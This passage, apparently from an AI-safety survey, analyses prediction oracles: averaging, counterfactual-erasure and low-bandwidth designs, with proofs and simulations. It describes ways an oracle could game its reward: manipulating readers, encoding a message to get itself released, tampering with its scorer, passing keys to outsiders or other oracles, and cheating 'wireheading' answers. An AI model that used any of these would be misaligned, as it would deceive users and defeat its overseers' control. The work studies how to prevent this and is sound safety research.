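Averaging works far more generally than this. May (2025), in *On the convergence of a perturbed one dimensional Mann's process*, recounts a theorem of Franks and Marzec that extends work by W. Robert Mann. For any continuous reaction function whose forecasts and outcomes both lie between 0 and 1, the mean of past outcomes converges to a self-confirming answer from any starting point. Repeating the latest outcome can fail even on r(z) = 1 − z, a pure underdog effect. Publishing 0.7 produces 0.3, publishing 0.3 produces 0.7,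 and the cycle repeats indefinitely. The average of the two, 0.5, is self-confirming.

May proves that convergence still occurs with small errors in the updating, if those errors shrink to zero fast enough. Random outcomes whose spread never shrinks, such as whether real appeals succeed, don't meet this condition, although averaging cancels much of their effect.

He also ran a numerical experiment on a zigzag function with three self-confirming answers, at 1/6, 1/3 and 3/5, where the slopes are −2, 4 and −4. These slopes are too steep for repetition to settle on any of the answers. All 1,000 averaging runs that started from 0 with small random errors ended at 3/5. With larger errors, 66% ended there and 34% at 1/6, so in this example noise affected which self-confirming answer the process found. No run ended at 1/3, which is unstable under averaging because the slope there is above 1.

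Retraining a machine-learning model on fresh data resembles repeating the latest outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review a theorem that such retraining reaches a single stable model if the data respond weakly enough to the model. For a single forecast scored by squared error, this means a slope between −1 and 1 everywhere. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) shows that older data help here too. On its measure of how strongly the data respond, retraining on only the latest dataset can fail to converge above 1, whereas averaging the last two datasets guarantees convergence up to about 1.155. The gain is modest, but the result covers models with many parameters, not just a single number.

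Averaging slows convergence. If the charity runs enough appeals at each forecast to measure the success rate, using the latest rate as the next forecast halves the distance to 0.6 each time. With the mean of all past appeals as the forecast, the total number of appeals has to grow about a hundredfold to cut the distance to a tenth.

A capable oracle might not simply average past outcomes. One reader of Armstrong's post suggested that the function that best explains the data could include a model of the oracle's earlier self, because past outcomes were the world's reaction to what that earlier system had announced. The new oracle would then report r(z), where z is what its predecessor would have said, and its successor would go one step further. The reader thought this process would probably reach a self-confirming answer eventually, but at any given moment it would be a finite number of steps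 behind. This is close to repeating the latest outcome, so a better understanding of the past could bring back the instability that plain averaging avoids.

If the reaction function has a jump, a settled forecast may be incorrect. In the dam example, an averaging oracle soon publishes forecasts at or just under 0.5. None of its forecasts is correct, although its record looks as good as that of Perdomo's coin-tossing forecaster.

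### False beliefs that come true

Armstrong saw a deeper problem in f taking only x as input. The oracle's own forecast is one of the causes of y. If outcomes differ because forecasts differed, the fit will have to attribute the difference to something in x.

His illustration uses the cubic reaction. Suppose x is the time of day, which has no effect on anything. The oracle has seen three outcomes: 0.707 in an even hour, −0.707 in an odd hour and 0.707 in the next even hour. If it treats the time as irrelevant, it reports their mean, about 0.236, and its later forecasts drift to 0.707 at all hours. But it might conclude that even hours are good and odd hours bad. It would then forecast 0.707 in every even hour and −0.707 in every odd one, and each forecast would prove exactly right because both figures are self-confirming.

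The penalty for complexity offers some protection, but only at the start. On those three outcomes, the constant has a total squared error of 4/3 and the odd-and-even rule has none, so the oracle adopts the false rule if the penalty for its extra complexity is less than 4/3. After that, every hour adds about 0.5 to the error the constant would have had, so the evidence for the false rule keeps growing.

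The bank-run example from *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* shows the harm this could do, since forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 are both self-confirming and attract nearby forecasts. Suppose two groups of banks are equally sound, but one group happens to have "Savings" in its names and had a few more runs in the early data. An oracle that picks up on the name could end up forecasting 0.9 for those banks and 0.1 for the rest, and depositors would make both forecasts true. More data of the same kind wouldn't expose the mistake. Swapping the forecasts for a while would, because the runs would move to the other banks, but few newspapers would want to cause runs as a test.

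Armstrong expected the trouble to be worst when the background information is rich and varied, because there would be many such coincidences. Fitting one function to all of them might become so hard that the oracle never converged, even where an oracle that also received its own forecasts as input would have found a simple rule. He suggested this as a possibility to explore but didn't demonstrate it.

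Adding the forecast z as an input, so that the oracle learns f(x, z), would remove the false beliefs, but the oracle would then need a way to choose z. If it picks the z with the lowest expected error, it becomes a forward-looking oracle, with the same incentives. If it looks for a z that equals f(x, z), it may find several and still have to choose between them, which is the freedom that worries Heitzig.

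### Could it reach a dangerous message?

When Armstrong first wrote about the backward-facing oracle, he accepted that its answers would change what people did, but denied that this was manipulation in most of the ways people fear. The frightening case resembles the coded profit forecast, in which a number encodes a computer program and a message persuading people to run it, and the program then makes the forecast come true. But almost any nearby number encodes nothing, and so doesn't lead people to run the program.

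An oracle that learns by drifting needs nearby forecasts to lead it to a number, as they do with the charity's 0.6. No nearby forecasts lead to the encoded program, so the oracle would have to hit on that number by chance, which Armstrong concluded was very unlikely. He judged the design better than his own for some problems and said it had held up better than he had expected.

One reader objected that this safety depended on the oracle failing to generalise. The system would miss a self-confirming answer because the past data contained nothing like it, and machine-learning researchers work hard to remove such failures. A more capable system could infer that the answer exists without having encountered anything close to it. Developers who kept to a less capable learner for safety would fall behind those who didn't.

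*Predicting perverse donors* splits the question in two. The first part is how well the exotic answers confirm themselves compared with ordinary ones. Armstrong thought a forecast that gets people to build a superintelligence might confirm itself almost perfectly on nearly any subject. The second part is whether the system can explore widely enough to find the exotic answers, and the tiny-target argument applies here only if the system explores by drifting.

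Christiano's reasoning establishes that a candidate function can't fit past data better by influencing events, but many functions may fit that data equally well and still differ on new questions. One might extrapolate from earlier cases, while another looks for an answer that will be true once people have read it. Treutlein and Hudson count the backward-facing oracle among the practical methods that lead to self-confirming predictions, and they warn that oracles trained to ignore their own influence may still optimise outcomes to find such predictions. Which kind of function training produces, including in large models trained on historical data, is an empirical question.

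It is hard to make a useful oracle without some of this ability. Another reader pointed out that users will want answers to questions quite unlike those in the training data, such as whether a $10 million grant to a particular laboratory would at least halve the time until regulators approve a cure for Alzheimer's disease. He thought moving gradually from easier questions to harder ones might be enough, but each step requires the system to generalise a little further, and producing the dangerous messages takes the same kind of generalisation.

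### Why Armstrong changed his mind

Armstrong told a reader who asked that he had basically gone back to thinking that avoiding manipulation required a counterfactual approach. He was no longer sure the backward-facing oracle was a useful concept, and he thought all self-confirming oracles had problems. He also withdrew the tiny-target argument because he now believed there were smoother ways to reach manipulation. He marked the original post as superseded by four later ones.

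His account of gradual learning describes one such route, but another requires no experience of people. Suppose a company would earn $100,000 if the oracle made no forecast. Each $1,000 that a forecast falls below that figure worries lenders and staff, which costs the company $2,000, and each $1,000 above it brings in an extra $2,000. The record starts with one poor result of $95,000, and the oracle always forecasts the mean of past results. It first forecasts $95,000, and the company earns $90,000. The mean falls to $92,500, so the company next earns $85,000. The forecast keeps dropping by $2,500 each time. Eighteen forecasts after the first, it reaches $50,000 and the company earns nothing.

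Each forecast was the average of past profits, with no coded message. If manipulation means choosing an answer for its effect on people, this oracle didn't manipulate anyone, but the owner still lost the company. Suppose the system also learns that gloomy forecasts tend to come true and lowers its forecasts to match. It is then using knowledge of how people react, though only to be accurate, and it is hard to say at what point that becomes manipulation. This fits Armstrong's remark that the problems "need not be cleanly of a 'manipulation' or 'non-manipulation' type".

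In a later discussion, Christiano agreed that the normal procedure converges to a fixed point but asked why that was bad. He wanted to get useful work out of machine learning without introducing powerful optimisation that works against people, and by that standard he saw no problem. He added that Armstrong didn't seem to be thinking in those terms, which made it hard to engage with Armstrong's reasons.

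The company example supports both of them. As Christiano would expect, the procedure isn't biased towards failure, and a first result of $105,000 would have sent the forecasts upwards instead. But an owner who asks for a forecast usually wants to know whether the business is sound. This business was sound, but the owner could not have learned that from the oracle's record of past profits, even though every figure in it was real.

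## Counterfactual oracles: predicting as if nobody will read the answer

If the company had kept some of its forecasts secret, the owner would have seen from the results in those years that the business earned about $100,000. Armstrong's counterfactual oracle learns only from records of this kind. Nobody reads its answers to a small random share of questions, and the oracle receives a score only on those questions. Its other answers may influence people a great deal, but it gains nothing from that.

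### One episode from question to score

Armstrong and O'Rourke start from a simpler design, in which the operators always switch the oracle off after it answers and before anyone reads the answer. The oracle would gain nothing by manipulating its readers, but it would also have no incentive to be right, so nobody could rely on its answers. The counterfactual oracle adds a reward for accuracy that is available only when nobody sees the answer.

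For the charity's appeal, with a 1% chance of erasure, an episode would go like this:

1. The charity asks how likely its next appeal is to reach the target.
2. The oracle answers with a probability, which goes into a protected memory that nobody can read.
3. A random device decides whether to erase the answer. It does so one time in a hundred.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then does the charity read the answer and publish it.
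5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. The charity runs the appeal without a forecast. An automatic system waits for the result, compares it with the stored answer and gives the oracle its score.

"Erasure" is a slightly misleading name, since the answer must remain stored until the automatic system has scored it. After an erasure, the operators must wait for the appeal to finish before the episode ends. If there is no erasure, they can start a new oracle on the next question immediately.

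The oracle answers before the random draw, so it can't prepare one answer for the public and another for the scorer. In step 4 it receives its reward before anyone reads the answer, so nothing readers do can change the reward. The oracle also gains no reward by giving *e*, the output that would get it released. If people read *e*, the oracle has already received a reward of zero. If there is an erasure, *e* reaches only a scoring program, which scores it as a bad prediction.

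*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) describes the same procedure with a biased coin and draws it as a diagram in which arrows show what affects what. For an ordinary oracle, arrows run from the answer to the state of the world and from there to the reward, so the oracle can increase its reward by giving an answer that changes the world. When people read the answer, the reward is fixed at zero, which removes the arrow from the world to the reward. When nobody reads it, the arrow from the answer to the world disappears. The reward still depends on the state of the world, but the oracle's answer can't affect that state.

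In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), Everitt, Kumar and colleagues diagram two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't. Only the world without readers has an arrow to the reward. Such diagrams make the logic easy to check, but they assume a perfectly rational system and a correct account of what causes what. If the designers have overlooked a way the answer can affect the outcome, the diagram will omit it too.

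### Why the best answer is the baseline

Let F be the quantity that the user asks about, o the oracle's answer and E the event of an erasure. Let I_E equal 1 if there is an erasure and 0 if there isn't. The reward is

R = I_E · S(F, o),

where S is a proper scoring rule, such as squared error with a minus sign. Published answers earn nothing, so the expected reward for an answer o is

P(E) · E[S(F, o) | E].

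After an erasure nobody has read o, so F can't depend on it:

E(F | E, o) = E(F | E) for every o.

The oracle is now in the position of the weather forecaster, who can't make it rain. A proper scoring rule gives the best expected score to an honest report of the expected value, so the best answer is

o = E(F | E),

which is the baseline.

The charity's numbers show what has changed. The forward-looking oracle had an expected error of q(1 − q) + (p − q)², and it could reduce the first term by persuading donors. In an erased episode q is 0.4 whatever the oracle answers, so its expected reward is

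−0.01 × [0.24 + (p − 0.4)²].

Nothing the oracle does can alter the 0.24, and the best it can do with the rest is to answer 0.4.

In the other ninety-nine episodes out of a hundred, the charity publishes 0.4. Donors respond, and the chance of success becomes 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. The published figure is now ten percentage points too low, and the oracle has no incentive to raise it, although 0.4 correctly predicts what would happen without a forecast. Someone who checked the published forecasts would find that half of the appeals had succeeded and might conclude that the oracle was badly calibrated. It should instead be judged on the erased appeals, of which about 40% succeed. Heitzig notes that researchers proposed counterfactual questions as recently as 2026, but objects that their premise becomes false as soon as somebody reads the answer.

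The chance of erasure only multiplies the expected reward, so any chance above zero leads to the same best answer. But it affects how much reward the oracle expects to lose by giving a different one. With a 1% chance of erasure, answering 0.6 instead of 0.4 lowers the expected reward by 0.0004. With a 0.001% chance, the loss is a thousandth of that. A perfect maximiser would give the best answer in both cases, but a real system has to learn from the erased episodes, so it learns more slowly when there are fewer of them.

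A user can ask several questions in one episode, and the scores add up. A user can also ask which outcome is most likely and how likely it is, but the scoring rule then needs more care. Suppose that without a forecast five candidates would have chances of 0.35, 0.25, 0.20, 0.18 and 0.02 of winning an election. The oracle names one candidate and gives that candidate's probability of winning. If that probability is q and the oracle reports it honestly, the expected squared error is q(1 − q). This is 0.23 for the favourite and 0.02 for the outsider, so the oracle would name the outsider, whose defeat is almost certain.

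Armstrong and O'Rourke avoid this with a different proper rule. In one version, the score is 2Fo − o², where F is 1 if the named candidate wins and 0 otherwise. An honest answer has an expected score of q², or about 0.12 for the favourite and 0.0004 for the outsider, so the oracle names the favourite. The two rules differ only by F². The difference is harmless for a fixed question in an erased episode, because the oracle can't influence F², but it matters once the oracle can choose which event to be scored on.

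### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that the oracle can't predict the random draw. If it could, it would still answer accurately when an erasure was coming. But it would have no incentive to do so when its answer was going to be public, because every public answer earns zero, whether it is honest, careless or manipulative. An oracle that doesn't know whether its answer will be erased does strictly better by answering accurately.

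The answer must also have no effect on the draw. Under squared error, the highest possible score is zero, which the oracle always gets when there is no erasure. An oracle that could prevent erasures would therefore gain by doing so. An erasure must also keep the answer from having any effect, which is difficult when other oracles are working on similar questions.

The scoring must also be secure. Wei Dai originally wrote in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* that a scorer that only measured the distance between two numbers would rule out cheating. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner replied that this was a large assumption. The scorer is a physical machine in the same world as the oracle. Making it hard to tamper with has the same weakness as confining an AI in a strong box, because the system may still search for a way around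 the barrier.

Dai thought that using a stored answer and a simple comparison would be much less risky than letting people see the answer before they recorded the outcome. That seems right, since the oracle would have to attack a small program instead of an audience. But the oracle would still have a motive to attack, and Dai later added a note saying he had changed his mind about the original claim. Christiano replied to Dai that ordinary training wouldn't push a system towards such an attack, which shifts the question from what the reward favors to what training produces.

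A secure scorer also needs an outcome to measure. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if, after an erasure, somebody still gives the treatment and the result reaches the scorer. If doctors dropped the treatment whenever they had no forecast, the oracle's score would not depend on whether the treatment works.

Finally, the oracle must be episodic, meaning that it maximizes only its score in the current episode. A forecast that the charity publishes today can still affect donors next month, when the oracle's answer may be hidden and scored. An oracle that maximized its total score could use a series of very bleak published forecasts to drive the donors away for good. Later appeals would almost certainly fail, so its expected squared error in the hidden episodes would drop from 0.24 to nearly zero. An episodic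 oracle gains nothing from the bleak forecasts, because it gets zero for each of them and later scores don't count.

### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the design with 26 fictional companies, numbered from 1 to 26. If nobody sees a forecast, company number i makes a profit of 26 − i, so the baselines run from 25 down to 0. If the forecast is public, investors and consumers react to it, and the profit becomes

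0.7 × baseline + 0.6 × forecast.

The oracle was a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. Its input identified the company, and its output was a forecast of the profit. It received feedback only after erasures.

Company 20 has a baseline of 6, so the counterfactual answer is 6. If the oracle publishes that, the company makes 4.2 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. For a published forecast p to come true, it must satisfy p = 4.2 + 0.6p, which gives p = 10.5. The same arithmetic for other companies gives the following figures.

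| Baseline and counterfactual answer | Profit after that answer is public | Self-confirming answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 7.8 | 10.5 |
| 12 | 15.6 | 21 |
| 25 | 32.5 | 43.75 |

As training went on, the network's average squared error fell to zero in erased episodes but not in published ones. Once the network has learned the baselines, every company that makes any profit makes 30% more than its published forecast. If each company comes up equally often, the average squared error in published episodes settles at about 19, and more training can't reduce it. The network would have to forecast 1.75 times each baseline to bring that error to zero. But it learns from the erased episodes, where those forecasts would be wrong for every company except company 26, whose profit is always zero.

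The experiment confirms that ordinary training on erased episodes can find the baselines, even though most of the oracle's answers are public and change what happens. But it provides little evidence about safety. The network has only 26 possible inputs, so it only has to memorise 26 numbers. It has no model of investors and could not have manipulated them under any reward. The set-up also lacked the incentive to exaggerate. The profits involve no chance, so the self-confirming answer has no error, and even a forward-looking oracle would have given it.

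Armstrong and O'Rourke plotted the errors against the number of erased episodes, because the network learns only from those. The plot therefore doesn't show the total number of questions needed. With a 1% chance of erasure, 500 erased episodes would take about 50,000 questions.

### Prediction without a reward

After a question from Christiano, Armstrong devised a version without a reward function, in which the oracle is a sequence predictor. It predicts the next observation from a history *h* of past observations and its own past predictions. Whenever the operators hide a prediction, they add a marker *e* to the history before the next observation.

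For each new question, the oracle gives its best prediction for a history that continues with *e*, whether or not an erasure then takes place. Suppose the charity's history contains 1,000 appeals, of which 990 had a published forecast and about half succeeded. The other ten carry the marker, and four of them succeeded. A predictor that takes the marker into account will answer about 0.4, while one that ignores it will answer about 0.5. (Ten appeals are too few for a reliable estimate, and a good predictor would also use whatever else it knew about the charity.)

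The condition for this to work resembles the one in the proof. For any two predictions p and p′,

P(next observation | h, e, p) = P(next observation | h, e, p′).

Once the history includes *e*, the prediction makes no difference to what comes next. Armstrong thought this made a counterfactual prediction easier to understand than a self-confirming one. To know what a self-confirming prediction will be, a user needs to know how the world would react to every possible answer. A counterfactual prediction doesn't depend on those reactions, because it describes what would have happened if nobody had seen it. An oracle with a good causal model of the world doesn't need the marker, because it can work out what to expect if an erasure occurs.

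Armstrong also suggested using the predictor to estimate how much a forecast might influence people. The user compares the prediction that assumes an erasure with the prediction that doesn't. For the charity, the two predictions are 0.4 and about 0.6, and for company 20 they are 6 and about 10.5. A wide gap suggests that publishing the forecast could change the outcome.

A small gap between the baseline and the self-confirming answer does not show that other answers would have little effect. Suppose the charity's reaction function were r(p) = 0.3 + 0.25p, with the same baseline of 0.4. The self-confirming answer would also be 0.4, so the gap would be zero, but publishing 0.8 would still raise the chance of success to 0.5. If there are several self-confirming answers, as in the bank-run example, the size of the gap depends on which one the predictor gives. The self-confirming answer also comes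 from the kind of predictor that the design is meant to replace, so a cautious user would have a program compare the two answers and report only whether the gap was large.

The same method extends from predictions to actions. Armstrong's formula picks the action with the highest expected score, but calculates the score as if some chosen factor, b, behaved as it would under a default action:

sum over b of P(b | default action) × E[score | b, action].

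Suppose an AI writes the charity's appeal letters and is scored on the average gift. The charity doesn't want it to raise money by frightening people. Calm donors give £10 and frightened donors give £30, whichever letter they receive. The standard letter frightens 10% of readers and an alarming one frightens 60%, so the average gifts are £12 and £22. The formula keeps the share of frightened readers at 10% for both letters, so both score £12. A clearer letter that brought in an extra £2 from everybody would score £14, so the AI would choose it. For an oracle, b is what people read, and the default is that they read nothing.

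### Could the erasures be imaginary?

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes an oracle that always shows users its answer. It erases answers only in the model it uses for planning. In that model, people always see a blank screen, and the oracle picks the answer that best predicts what they would then do.

The model has to describe a situation that never occurs in the data. If the charity has published a forecast for every appeal, its records don't directly show how donors behave without one. Armstrong's real erasures can be seen as experiments that supply the missing observations. The 2021 paper suggests also using past occasions when people received an answer to a different question that gave them no information about the current one. For example, records of appeals during which the charity had published only a forecast of its heating bill would be nearly as useful as records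 of erasures. This could greatly reduce the number of answers that have to be erased, but somebody has to judge which forecasts were really unrelated, and a mistake would put the forecasts' influence back into the baseline.

### Erasure as the choice of training examples

Dai's post describes the design in machine learning terms. In supervised learning, a system learns from inputs paired with correct answers, called labels. Here the question is the input, the outcome is the label, and an erasure means that the developer has selected the episode for training. The people or machines that produce the label may see the question, but the oracle's answer must not affect the label. The learning is also "online", meaning it continues while the system is in use, so the oracle can adjust when the world changes. Dai warns that a system built with the methods of the time might perform very badly while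 it was still adjusting.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) keep reactions to published answers out of training in a different way. They use a fixed dataset that is never updated with the consequences of the system's own answers.

The argument for choosing training episodes at random comes from Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, a blog post carried on the reference site Arbital. Developers usually collect labelled data, train a system on it and then put the system to use. This can go wrong if the world changes and the data become out of date, or if the data contain accidental patterns that don't hold elsewhere. Christiano's remedy, counterfactual oversight, is to keep drawing training cases at random from those the system has already handled in use. Because the system can't tell which cases will be chosen,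 it can't distinguish training from use, so if it behaves well in training, it should also behave well in use.

This protects the oracle from the false beliefs that a backward-facing oracle can make come true. The high forecasts for the "Savings" banks came true only because depositors read them. After an erasure, depositors see no forecast, and those banks have runs no more often than other equally sound ones. Forecasts based on the false belief then score badly, and training corrects the belief, provided depositors aren't still reacting to forecasts they read earlier. Training only on published forecasts would never provide this evidence.

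Christiano's guarantee covers the system's behaviour, not the outcomes. He developed the idea for a different task, which he describes in Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*. A machine that makes many fast decisions, such as one that trades assets, flips a biased coin whenever it needs human feedback. If the coin comes up heads, with a probability of, say, 0.001%, the machine consults a person, who can take hours to reply. Whatever the result, it predicts what the person would say if consulted and acts on that prediction. Because the machine can't predict the coin, it can answer this counterfactual question by predicting what the person will say given that the coin comes up heads. When the coin does come up heads, the prediction can be checked against the person's real reply.

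In that task, the person's judgement is the right standard whether or not the machine consults anyone. For a public forecast, the hidden and published cases look the same when the oracle answers but turn out differently. The charity's oracle answers 0.4 in both cases, but this matches the true chance only when the answer is hidden.

The guarantee is also statistical. Random selection makes the training episodes representative, but it doesn't screen answers before people read them. If each answer has a 1% chance of being erased, and the oracle gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 questions, people will read about 99 dangerous answers for every one that is scored.

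Christiano expected random selection to be more than most applications need, and he doubted that researchers would ever have to use cryptographically secure random numbers for it. He valued it because it showed that a very robust solution with fairly little overhead exists, even for extremely capable systems. He also gave two reasons to keep the chance of consulting a person above zero. Someone who steps in once a century may have forgotten what to do, and the system needs examples to learn from. A weak system needs many examples, while one that already understands people well can manage with few. The designers of a counterfactual oracle must also choose how often to collect examples, but each of its examples leaves the user without an answer.

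## Four oracle designs in one simulated world

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, lets the user read every answer but restricts the oracle to a short list of answers that the user thinks are safe. Its reward depends on what happens after people read its choice, so it can still gain by influencing them. Armstrong later compared this design with the counterfactual oracle and two others in a small simulation that used the same reaction function for all four.

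### Safety from a short list

An oracle with unrestricted output can write something dangerous. The profit forecast that spelled SUPERINT needed fourteen digits, so an oracle that can only pick a whole number from −5 to 5 could not send such a message. A choice among ten answers carries about 3.3 bits of information, and a choice among a million carries only about 20 bits, slightly more than four random letters.

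Armstrong and O'Rourke treat the danger as a problem of secret messages. If the oracle could pass a key to an outsider, Eve, she would use it to give the oracle its full reward. Eve must be almost certain of the key, so a vague hint is useless. Suppose there are 64 possible keys, and the user, Alice, asks which of ten doors is safe. With only ten possible answers, the oracle can't tell Eve which of the 64 keys is correct, so its best option is to name the safe door.

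The protection fails if the oracle also optimizes for the next question. Two answers, each chosen from ten options, allow 100 combinations, enough to identify any of the 64 keys, so the design must be episodic. Two oracles running at the same time can also send a key between them without communicating with each other. If the second would complete the message whenever only a few bits were missing, the first has a reason to send the earlier bits.

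The remedy is to reward each oracle, which ends its episode, before another one answers. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, each of ten doors leads to ten more, and a painted sign behind the correct first door confirms that Alice is on the right track. She asks about the first set, goes through the door, sees the sign and gives the oracle its full reward before she asks about the second set. The first oracle couldn't send the whole key, and sending part of it would have earned no extra reward, so the second oracle has no partial key to complete. The design therefore works best on problems that a user can split into small steps and check one at a time.

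If an oracle gives little weight to later episodes, Alice can make it lose more reward by signalling than it would gain. She can shorten the list and ask questions with one clearly best answer, so that any other choice loses a lot of reward. With a counterfactual oracle, she can allow fewer decimal places. If the charity's oracle answers 0.41 instead of 0.40 to send a signal, and the chance of erasure is 1%, it loses an expected reward of 0.000001. If it may use only one decimal place, the smallest possible change is 0.1, which loses a hundred times as much.

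A short list limits what the oracle can say, but its choice can still have large effects. Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies whose average profits fell from 23 for the first to −2 for the last. A small neural network was given 14 of them at a time and had to name the most profitable. In one version, an odd-numbered company gained 10 when the network named it, and an even-numbered one lost 10. Naming the ninth company would raise its average profit from 15 to 25, above the 23 which the first company averages when it isn't named. The first, third, fifth, seventh and ninth would each usually come top if named, so the network could be right about any of them, and investors would learn little from its answer about which company was the soundest.

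In *Contest* (2019), Armstrong offered $1,000 in prizes for safe and useful questions to put to either design. His own example was a funder who can't tell which of a million AI safety projects deserves support. The funder asks a low-bandwidth oracle to name a team, picks a second team at random, and rewards the oracle if, a year later, the funder judges that the named team has done better. This lets the funder ask a vague question without discussing at length what "better" means. But the oracle's recommendation brings its team money, and the judge may know which team it recommended, so the answer could partly confirm itself. In *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, Armstrong split the prize for the low-bandwidth design between Wei Dai, who suggested using it to predict crime, and a user called William_S, who wanted it to criticise plans.

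A reader of *Contest* described a worse case. Suppose a hostile AI is about to take power and would give the oracle the maximum reward, and one plan on the list would stop that AI. The oracle would then recommend a different plan. Every item on the list is harmless to read, but the oracle's choice determines whether anyone stops the hostile AI.

### A reaction function with a cheating answer

In the simulation, an oracle publishes a number x between −5 and 5 on each turn, and an outcome y follows. The loss is the squared error, (x − y)². The average outcome depends on x as follows:

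f(x) = 2x + 2 if x is −1 or less,

f(x) = x + 1 if x is between −1 and 1,

f(x) = −x²/2 + 19x/6 − 2/3 if x is 1 or more.

The curve crosses the line f(x) = x at −2 and at 4, so both forecasts are self-confirming. The slope at −2 is 2, so nearby forecasts move away from it. The slope at 4 is −5/6, so nearby forecasts move towards it.

The outcomes also vary at random around their average. There is no variation when x is −2.5 or less. Above that, the standard deviation is 1 until x reaches 1, and from then on it equals x. The expected loss is

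(x − f(x))² + (standard deviation at x)²,

which has the same two parts as the charity's expected error, one for misreporting and one for uncertainty.

Leaving cheating aside, publishing −2.5 gives the lowest expected loss. The outcome is then exactly −3, for a loss of 0.25. The honest answer of −2 has a loss of 1, all of it from random variation. A forward-looking oracle would therefore give the false answer, because it makes the outcome easier to predict.

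Armstrong then added an exception in a tiny range around 2.5, where the curve no longer applies and the oracle can have a loss of zero. The exception represents "wireheading", which here means getting a perfect score by hacking the set-up or tricking the user. He made the range tiny because he expected such answers to be rare. A loss of zero means the outcome matches the forecast, so the cheating answer is also self-confirming.

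### What each oracle learned

Armstrong ran each of the first three designs 1,000 times, for 10,000 turns a run. The first was a backward-facing oracle, which he called "deluded" because it ignores its own effect on the outcome. It starts with a random number and then publishes the mean of all past outcomes. It ended at 4 in 69.3% of the runs and got stuck at −5 in 30.7%.

The oracle can reach −5 quickly. If it starts by publishing −3, the outcome is −4, so it publishes −4 next. That produces −6, which lowers the mean outcome to −5, so it publishes −5. The next outcome is −8 and the mean falls to −6, but the oracle can't go below −5, so it repeats −5 indefinitely and every outcome is −8. Without the limit, its forecasts would have kept falling forever. Where a run ends depends largely on the first number, since 30% of the starting range lies below −2, almost the same as the share of runs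 that ended at −5.

A forecast of 4 is correct on average, and its loss of 16 comes entirely from random variation. A forecast of −5 has a lower loss, 9, but the outcome there doesn't vary, and the oracle is wrong by three every time. In the runs that ended at 4, the loss was lower in the early turns than after the oracle had settled, so further learning led it to a forecast where the outcome was less predictable.

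Armstrong remarked that with a steeper parabola, 4 would no longer attract forecasts and the oracle would behave chaotically. As with 4z(1 − z), this is true if the oracle repeats the latest outcome, but not if it averages outcomes. None of his averaging runs ended at 2.5, which fits his earlier tiny-target argument.

The second design was a low-bandwidth oracle that could publish only the 11 whole numbers from −5 to 5. It spent 1,000 turns trying them in rotation, about 90 times each, and then repeated whichever had the lowest average loss. It chose −2 in 50.3% of the runs and −3 in 49.7%. Both have an expected loss of 1, so the scoring couldn't distinguish −2, which is right on average although the outcome varies, from −3, which is always wrong because it produces an outcome of −4. The choice depended on whether the outcomes at −2 happened to vary slightly less or more than usual during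 the trials.

The third oracle worked the same way but had 101 possible answers, spaced 0.1 apart. It tried each about ten times. It found both the loss of 0.25 at −2.5 and the loss of zero at 2.5, and published 2.5 for all the remaining turns.

The fourth was a counterfactual oracle, in Armstrong's version without a reward. Each turn had a 10% chance of an erasure, which replaced the published number with 0. The oracle averaged only the outcomes that followed erasures. When the published number is 0, the average outcome is 1, and the forecast quickly settled there. Over 10,000 turns, about 1,000 outcomes would follow erasures, enough to bring the forecast typically within about 0.03 of 1.

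Armstrong gives this oracle's expected loss as (x − 1)² and reports that it fell to zero. This leaves out the random variation. After an erasure, the outcome has an average of 1 and a variance of 1, so the expected squared error is

(x − 1)² + 1,

and it can't fall below 1. The best forecast is still 1, so the slip doesn't affect what the oracle learns. It does affect the comparison, because a loss of zero would make the counterfactual oracle look as accurate as the one that cheated.

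On the other 90% of turns, people read the forecast of 1, and the average outcome rises to 2. The forecast's expected loss against these outcomes is 2. A user who treated the answer as an ordinary forecast would find it too low by 1 on average, just as the charity's published 0.4 was too low.

| Oracle | Published number | Average outcome | Loss from misreporting | Loss from variation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
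| Averaging (69.3% of runs) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Averaging (30.7%) | −5 | −8 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 11 answers (50.3%) | −2 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 answers (49.7%) | −3 | −4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 answers | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Counterfactual, answer public | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Counterfactual, answer erased | 0 (forecast of 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The losses are a poor guide to which oracle to trust. The only perfect score belongs to the oracle that cheats. If a published zero counts as silence, the baseline is 1, and only the counterfactual oracle reports it. (Unlike in the charity's case, silence and a forecast of zero are the same here by definition, so the baseline depends on Armstrong's choice of zero as the replacement.)

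### What Armstrong built in by hand

The difference between the 11-answer and 101-answer oracles depends on where Armstrong put the cheating answer. He put it at 2.5, which the 101-answer oracle can give but the 11-answer oracle, limited to whole numbers, can't. If he had put it at 3, both would have found it, and if he had put it at 2.53 with a narrow enough range, both would have missed it. So the simulation isn't evidence that 11 answers are safe or that 101 are too many. A longer list is more likely to include a dangerous answer, but a short list is safe only if the user correctly judges each answer on it.

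The 101-answer oracle discovered the cheat by publishing it about ten times during its trials. This was harmless in the simulation, but if the answer had got a real oracle released, one trial would have been enough, and the user would have had no later turns to notice the pattern. A very capable oracle might not need a trial, because it could predict the answer's effect from its knowledge of people. The simulated oracles have no such knowledge and only compare averages, so their behaviour can't show whether a trained system would look for this kind of answer.

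Armstrong also gave the counterfactual oracle perfect isolation. Each outcome depends only on the number published on that turn, and an erasure removes that number completely. There are no other oracles, and the scorer is one line of arithmetic that no output can corrupt. Under these assumptions, the erasure proof already guarantees that the best forecast is 1, and running the program confirms that a simple average can find it.

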